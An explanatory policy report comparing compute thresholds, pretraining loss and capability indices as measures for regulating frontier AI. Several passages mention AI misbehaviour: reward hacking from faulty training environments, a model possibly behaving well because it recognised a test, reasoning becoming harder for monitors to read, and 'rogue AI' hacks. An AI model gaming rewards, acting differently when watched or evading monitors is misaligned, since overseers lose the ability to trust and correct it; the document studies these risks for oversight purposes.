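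Even a regulator who knew the rate would have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to keep covering a fixed danger, such as the ability to help an amateur make a weapon, has to fall as methods improve. One meant to single out the most advanced models has to follow the leading developers and rise if they use more compute. The EU defines its strictest class by comparison with the most advanced models, which is an argument for raising its threshold when training runs grow. California's law is about catastrophic risk, and a dangerous model doesn't become safer when a competitor builds a stronger one, so the argument there is for lowering the threshold.

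### Claude models below California's threshold

The strongest evidence against the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which is mainly about pretraining loss, chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and that "in many cases they used considerably less" (quoted by backslashN). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated the point on social media, adding that it applied to models "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The compute totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving that stage out.

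The wording allows for exceptions. Nesov considers it consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10<sup>26</sup>, and places several earlier Opus models below that figure. "Considerably less" is also vague, because a model could have used 80% less than 10<sup>26</sup> and still be at twice the EU's threshold. The disclosure is therefore stronger evidence against California's figure than against the EU's.

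If Nesov is right about the largest models, Anthropic still counts as a large frontier developer in California and must publish a safety framework. But its smaller models are not frontier models under SB 53, so however capable they are, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases them, and losing control of one doesn't count as a critical safety incident. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure by 机器之心, points out that the same problem arises in New York, whose RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

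According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that in the coming years a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. That company could build the most capable model in the world and still not count as a frontier developer under SB 53, so it would owe California neither a framework nor an incident report.

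IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, another Chinese report, gives McCandlish's argument that the threshold has already failed once, because relying on 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That could equally mean the compute threshold or the law's requirement of serious harm. Failing to meet either would have been enough to exclude the hack, so a lower compute threshold alone might not have brought it within the law.

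Anthropic wants to keep the compute test, but since June 2026 it has proposed lowering its threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish says the company called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, and expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

### What the total leaves out

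Caputo was only partly right to expect that reasoning models would break the link between compute and ability as the returns from larger pretraining runs diminished. Pretraining began to improve again in 2026, as thezvi notes, and Kaplan attributes the small training totals to better algorithms. But several other ways to make a model more capable also add little or nothing to the official training compute figure.

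Reinforcement learning counts under SB 53, but outsiders can't easily estimate its compute. The model writes many attempted answers, and the developer trains it on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual six. The formula for pretraining leaves out this compute, and outsiders can't add it without knowing how many tokens the model wrote. Model size also became a poor guide to ability because developers can gain a lot of ability from reinforcement learning and better data. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model, but Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

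Training compute does not include the computation a model uses to answer questions. The example model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token it writes. If it reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering instead of replying in 500, it uses twenty times as much computation and may solve problems that it previously got wrong, but its training compute is still 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Caputo doubts that the EU can count this additional computation, because doing so would require quite a broad reading of the Act's phrase about cumulative compute used for training.

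Distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's training run by training its own model on a stronger model's outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, because trailing companies also copy methods, buy the same training environments and read published research. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draft so closely. On that estimate, drafting roughly halves their lag, and their own training compute doesn't reflect that gain.

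A company can do the same with its own models. According to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Anthropic finished training a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but, instead of releasing it, used it to write training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is unclear how much of Opus's training compute a regulator should add to Sonnet's total. The preamble to the EU's Act includes computation for generating synthetic data, but that could mean only the compute Opus used to write the text, or also a share of the far larger amount used to train Opus. SB 53's rules for counting compute don't mention the model that supplied the data.

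Open models raise a similar question about who is responsible. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the total exceeds California's threshold, although neither company's share does.

### Predictions of how many models would cross

Expectations were wrong for both thresholds, in opposite directions. In 2024, the Commission expected the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold to cover a handful of companies, but by April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it.

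Growth in training compute fell short of its earlier trend at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, which OpenAI broke when it released the model in the summer of 2025. Outside estimates of compute can also place a whole family of models on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Nesov had estimated Anthropic's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, partly by working backwards from prices and likely profit margins. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov reworked the assumptions to see how the true figure could be about a quarter of that.

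Efficiency probably explains much of both errors. Better methods and cheaper chips brought 10<sup>25</sup> within reach of more companies, while the leading developers found that a smaller model could often perform better and cost less to run, which left them little reason to sell a larger one. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the end of 2024, even though Sonnet did better on a number of benchmarks.

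Lawmakers could make the count steadier by using a relative threshold, such as one tenth of the largest training run so far. The threshold would rise only when the largest run grew. But the regulator would have to know the size of that run, and California doesn't require anyone to report it. Developers would also find it harder to plan, because a competitor's run could change whether the law covered theirs.

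### Chips, power and the capacity to run agents

Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Hardware figures reflect more of this use than the size of a single training run, which reflects little of it.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could together perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three and a half hours. A developer that spreads a training run of that size over three months needs only about one in 600 of them. Regulators can therefore use world chip sales to track how fast the industry is expanding, but a run that crosses a legal threshold uses far too few chips to be noticeable in the sales figures.

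Figures on who uses the chips are more helpful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, up from a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world total, so a regulator who watches only those five companies will see most frontier development but miss most of the chips. Much of the remaining computing power may be doing ordinary commercial work, but it could support a great many training runs above 10<sup>26</sup>.

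Regulators can use electricity consumption to check training compute without relying on the developer. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server, networking and cooling, so the 32,000-chip run needs around 45 megawatts for three months. Utilities and planning offices know about sites of that size, and satellites can photograph them. But none of these sources shows whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a site can gain a lot of computing power without drawing more electricity.

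Executive Order 14110 of 2023 applied US reporting rules to hardware as well as models. It covered data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, and models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The two thresholds were reasonably well matched, because a data centre at the limit, running at 40% of its peak capacity, could complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in about a month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

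Hardware also limits how many AI agents can work at the same time, a number that no training threshold measures. If all 20 million H100 equivalents ran the 400-billion-parameter model at 40% of their peak speed, they would generate about ten billion tokens a second, enough for 200 million agents at 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be considerably lower, because chips running a model usually spend much of their time moving data in memory. Even so, companies could run several times as many agents as before without training anything new, and a regulator who tracked only training runs would not see the increase.

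Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose measuring all of a company's compute instead of single training runs. Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, type of chip, model, data and purpose, and then publish the share of compute used for each purpose. In their example, a company spends 66% of its compute on research into new capabilities under normal conditions. When it is holding back, it spends 20% on that research and 51% on serving customers. They designed the system to verify a slowdown, but in ordinary times it would also let officials see a company move a large share of its chips from customers to research before any new model appeared. They concede that their basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

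### Compute as a first filter

Training compute is now a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but regulators can still use it to decide which models require testing. No agency could examine every model that developers release. A compute threshold excludes nearly all of them with very little effort, and regulators can apply it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

Excluding a dangerous model from the stricter rules is much worse than including a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model pays for some tests, and officials then release the model from those rules. But nobody tests an excluded model, so the mistake may stay hidden until someone gets hurt. This is a good argument for setting the threshold low, as Anthropic proposes. A low threshold also lasts longer. Suppose lawmakers set it at a tenth of the compute that a developer currently needs to reach some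 dangerous ability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the threshold will work for about 25 months. If it falls tenfold, the threshold will work for only a year, so California's yearly review would only just keep up.

In practice, a filter can easily become the whole rule. Caputo predicted that the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> figure would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff and the AI Office has too few people to evaluate every general-purpose model. Being left out may soon matter more in California too. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a state report of 16 November that recommends that licensed independent organisations continuously assess major developers' models and that officials be able to halt a model in an emergency. The legislature would have to decide who counts as a major developer.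 If it relied on 10<sup>26</sup> alone, the company Kaplan has in mind, which stays at the frontier with small training runs, would avoid the assessments.

Repeatedly lowering the threshold can't work for long either. As the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have to drop to about 10<sup>24</sup> after two years and 10<sup>23</sup> after four to keep covering that ability. At the speeds assumed above, 32 H100s can perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations in three months. Many universities and small companies have that many chips, so the filter would no longer exclude much.

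A regulator can delay that point by adding other criteria for regulation. One is the total compute a company uses for AI research. A developer that stays at the frontier with small training runs still needs a vast number of chips for its experiments, so this criterion would cover it even if no single run came near 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would not cover a small company that had distilled a leading model's abilities into its own model. To regulate that company, officials have to test the finished model, and they need the power to designate it regardless of its training compute, as the Commission already can.

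## Pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress

Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage of training, whereas training compute measures what a developer puts into a model. Loss therefore reflects better data and algorithms as well as bigger runs. Developers have tracked it privately for years, and in late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published their figures. OpenAI wants the industry to base shared limits on pretraining loss, while Anthropic thinks a limit on loss alone could make AI development less safe.

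### How to calculate it

A base model predicts text one token at a time, and for each position it gives a probability to every token it knows. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token in the test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

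L = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. L is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. It is measured in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15. Half of it comes from the last token, which had a probability of only 0.1. Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, where L is the loss. Here it is about 3.2, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between about three equally likely tokens.

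Small differences in loss matter because they add up over a text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about three million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

### OpenAI's readings and the limits it proposes

OpenAI published its series on 22 November 2026 in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. The third column below shows each loss as the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

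| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

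Pachocki values loss partly because it remains useful as models improve. Most of the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were close to saturation by the time of GPT-4, while loss has kept falling. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them a warning before the stage that may make a model more dangerous. Loss also measures progress the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. This matters to Pachocki because AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics.

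But the last column of the table only records what happened, and nobody can yet use it to forecast. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, goes further and says nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which value. A regulator who learns that a model has reached 0.70 therefore knows that it is probably more capable than its predecessors, but cannot tell from that value whether it can, for example, design a pathogen.

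Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning steps that a model writes out. Near 0.68 to 0.70, Pachocki also expects today's main methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well, and models to recognise more often that someone is testing them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal does not specify a first limit or a date.

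Pachocki concedes that companies' loss figures are hard to compare because they use different test texts and training data, and that loss does not correspond to any task people care about. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers similarly note that a low score does not prove accuracy, because a model can predict a common error in a text very well. Pachocki also concedes that loss misses progress outside pretraining, above all the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning.

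The fourth weakness is that nobody knows how low loss can go. No model could predict a text perfectly, because some of what people write is arbitrary, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 has removed half of its avoidable error, but only a quarter if the lowest possible loss is 0.50. Limits spaced evenly along the scale would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability, and regulators would not know how much larger.

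### Has loss started to fall seven times faster?

OpenAI's readings drew attention mainly because they show loss starting to fall much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), plots loss against date for the 13 models OpenAI had disclosed and fits a line made of two straight segments. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. With so few models the ratio is imprecise, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

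The two rates differ enough to change what a government should do this winter. OpenAI's internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. It would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, in early 2027, at the recent rate, but would take nearly a year and a half at the old rate.

Some of the bend could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out, and says OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry about 5% more information, and GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old tokenizer. That would be a clear improvement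 on GPT-4's 0.91, whereas the chart shows almost none. An error of this kind would make progress before 2026 look too slow and so exaggerate the ratio, but it couldn't produce a bend in 2026, two years after the change.

The readings may be accurate but have a more ordinary explanation, in which case the pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next big model came five or six months after Spud, which was long enough for a larger training run of three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it already had. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration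 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. A company can work through a backlog only once, so loss should fall more slowly afterwards unless AI's contribution grows.

Anthropic's figures, as listed by 机器之心, offer a partial check, since a general acceleration in the field should show up there too. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, a fall of about 0.020 a year. By November, Anthropic's strongest internal model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. The rate roughly doubled, which is less dramatic than the steep downward turn 机器之心 describes in 2026. Even this overstates the change, because the newest model is unreleased, while the older ones are dated by their release, some time after Anthropic trained them.

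A doubling would still be important, but it is far less than sevenfold, which suggests that much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. METR's comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score based on many benchmarks, also suggests this. 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration of similar size in the index, so a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in ability.

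### Why a limit on loss could stop the weaker model

On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss series and a reply to OpenAI's proposal. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing the base model's loss. OpenAI's own models are an example, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and 机器之心 report. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which higher is better.

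| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose developers had agreed in early 2025 not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89. GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit and o3 would have stayed within it, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Moving the limit would not have helped, because any limit high enough to rule out o3, at 0.902, would also have ruled out GPT-4.5, at 0.876. A limit also could not have separated o3 from GPT-4o, because their losses differ by only 0.002, even though their scores differ by 22 points.

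Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. A regulator who watched only loss between June 2024 and February 2025 would have concluded that Anthropic had made no progress.

OpenAI's reasonable answer to this, given by Pachocki, is that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later work draws them out. On that view, GPT-4.5's lower loss indicated what the model could have done with the reinforcement learning that OpenAI gave o3. That potential matters to a regulator who wants to know what may arrive next year, but much less to one deciding whether o3 needs safety tests before its release next week, since o3 was the more capable product. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using loss as a threshold for duties on individual models than against using it as an early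 warning.

### How developers might respond to a limit

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They normally adjust a model's weights by smaller and smaller amounts towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change this final stage. They could also add other goals to the training, or switch to text diffusion, which trains a model to refine a whole passage at a time rather than predict the next token. Or they could let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that none of this has to harm the model's performance after reinforcement learning.

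Raising a model's measured loss would cost a developer almost nothing, because customers pay for what the finished model can do and never see its loss. Lowering a capability score costs more, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching that lie. The problem can also arise without bad faith. Once a lower loss brings new restrictions, engineers choosing between two equally good training methods will tend to pick the one with the higher loss.

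The third objection concerns safety. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will probably apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, and may move ordinary next-token training into that later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of tasks with rewards. A mistake in one of them can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task, and intense training strengthens the habit. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another drawback from Anthropic's reply. Developers could use the time they gain under a limit to look for better training methods, and their models might then improve very quickly once the limit moved.

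Anthropic's evidence on safety comes from four models that went through post-training together. In automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test and may have behaved well for that reason. The comparison varies the strength of the base model, so it gives some reason to think that better pretraining is safe, but it can't show how much harm extra reinforcement learning would do.

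Kaplan acknowledges that better pretraining also creates a safety risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and concludes that limiting pretraining alone is the greater risk. Any limit would apply to both companies, so neither is neutral, but they agree that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning and that lower loss makes reasoning harder to monitor.

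Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other indicators:

- capability indices such as the ECI, measured after post-training;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people.

Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test the strongest unreleased models, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Kaplan also supports waiting some days between finishing a new frontier model and using it to develop its successors, so that evaluators have time to examine it.

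### What a regulator would need before using loss

Microsoft has shown that two companies can measure loss on the same scale. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, as saying that the two losses are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman also called the access to OpenAI's test text a special case. Without such an arrangement, comparing losses between companies is of little use. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but these come from different tests, so the gap is not evidence that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well.

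A regulator would therefore have to supply a common test text, or more likely several. OpenAI's code is a sensible choice for a company that builds coding agents, but Pachocki admits that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Adding scientific writing and ordinary prose in several languages would be fairer to developers with different training data. The test set would also need to be large. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, a sample of 10,000 independent tokens gives a standard error of 0.02, about as much as OpenAI's loss used to fall in a year. A million tokens would reduce the error to 0.002. Real tokens depend on their neighbours, so the regulator would need more than a million to get the same precision, although testing every model on the same text makes estimates of the differences between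 models more precise.

For different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which spreads the total information over the length of the original text:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

If Company A's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token, its total loss is 200 nats. If Company B's tokenizer splits the same passage into 200 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.95 nats per token, its total loss is 190 nats. A's model has the lower loss per token, but B's predicts the passage better, with a loss of 0.274 bits per byte compared with 0.289 for A's. Measuring loss per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, but a company whose training data happen to resemble the test still has an advantage.

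The test text also has to stay out of the training data, which is difficult because programmers copy code from one project to another. A model's training data may include most of a passage even if it does not include the test file. AI systems also now write much new code, and a model may be unusually good at predicting text written by related models. The safest material is recent, unpublished and written by people. Officials would have to replace it regularly and run some older models on both the old and new texts to tell a change in AI from a change in the test.

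Finally, the regulator needs access to the base model. Outsiders can't calculate its loss from the product on sale, because post-training changes the model's predictions and companies often don't reveal the probabilities behind them. A developer would have to keep a copy of the base model and let auditors run the test on it. The auditors should check for manipulation in both directions, since a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to lower its loss by training on the test, and one approaching a legal limit has a reason to raise it. To detect a deliberately raised loss, auditors would need the training records, including how the run ended, and could compare the reported loss with the developer's own forecasts from smaller runs.

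The Commission could start on some of this under existing law, because it can add indicators to the EU's compute threshold by delegated act. Until a common test exists, regulators can compare each company's new models with its earlier ones if the company keeps the same test text and tokenizer and reports its internal models as well as those it sells.

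## Tracking general ability across many benchmarks

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a developer adds after pretraining, so regulators also need a measure of what finished models can do. Benchmarks provide one, but a single benchmark usually saturates too soon to show a trend, and last year's models score close to zero on a test hard enough to challenge this year's.

Three organisations have built measures meant to outlast any one test. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. METR times people on a set of tasks and reports how long a task, measured in human time, each model can handle. The OECD asks experts to rate AI on written scales. Epoch AI's index is the most useful for judging whether a compute threshold still fits, because it covers by far the most models. Legislators will find METR's hours and the OECD's levels easier to understand, but METR ran short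 of hard tasks in 2026, and the OECD's levels are too broad to register a year's progress reliably.

### How one index joins old tests to new ones

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on item-response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

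expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(A − D)</sup>)

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and s is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates these numbers together from the models' scores, which is possible because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

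Suppose an old model took only an old test, a new model took only a new test, and a middle model took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let s be 1 for both tests and let the old test's difficulty be 0.

| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | – | 50% | 4 |

The middle model's 88% on the old test puts its ability at 2. It scores 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above the model's ability, or 4. The new model scores 50% on the new test, so its ability is also 4. That puts the new model 4 units ahead of the old one, although the two never took the same test.

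This chain depends on the middle model. If a marking error raised its old-test score from 88% to 89%, its estimated ability would rise by 0.1. The same one-point error at 97% would raise it by 0.4, because scores near the ceiling carry little information about ability. Epoch AI therefore requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, which require at least two results between 5% and 95% in the field.

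Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and the scale has no maximum. A score means nothing alone, but a ten-point gain should in theory represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

Two features of the index would cause problems in a legal text. Epoch AI refits the whole model whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. The scores also have wide margins of error. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.03, with an interval from about 149 to 157. If a law had required a review once a model reached 152, GPT-5.2 would have triggered it by 0.03 points. Lawmakers could set the threshold as a number of points above a named older model, with both scores taken from the same fit, and specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval must reach it.

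The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers may report only their better results, so Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train models for particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and if they do, the scores understate how far those models lag behind. Because the index measures broad ability, a specialised model can score low even if it is very capable in its own field. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill would have to test for that skill directly.

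### Measuring ability in human working time

METR avoids arbitrary units by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, and the model itself usually works much faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

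METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. METR then gives the same instructions to an AI agent, meaning a model with tools and software that lets it work in steps, and runs it six times on each task. A program scores every attempt. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

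ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log<sub>2</sub> t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes on the task, a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how quickly its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

METR's December 2025 result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the choice of 50% matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The left side of the equation is 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so b is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. At 95% the left side is 2.94, which is 7.3 doublings below 289 minutes. On this curve, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less.

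METR later recalculated its results with a larger set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last two rows below follow from the curve and are not METR's own estimates.

| Chance of success | December 2025 result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | about 294 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | about 49 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 17 minutes |
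| 95% | 2 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

For the same model, the 50% horizon hardly moved, but the implied 95% horizon more than tripled. Officials could not safely use this curve for a rule that let agents work unsupervised on tasks they complete 95% of the time. They would need tests with many short tasks, designed to measure that level of reliability.

### What happened when METR ran out of hard tasks

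METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate a horizon, and by early 2026 models were failing too few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein wrote at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

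The leap almost disappears at 80% reliability, where the test still had plenty of tasks the models failed. Metavert lists an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and about 66 minutes for GPT-5.2. A regulator who saw only the 50% figures would have concluded that AI agents had doubled in ability over the winter.

METR had already tried to extend the range it could measure by moving to a suite of 228 tasks in January, but it had human times for only 5 of the 31 long ones (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, METR described even this suite as nearly saturated. In March it corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. METR explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to modeling choices as the suite approached saturation. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it considered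 measurements above 16 hours unreliable. As of early October its horizon page had no later update, so the best-known chart of AI progress had gone at least five months without a new official measurement.

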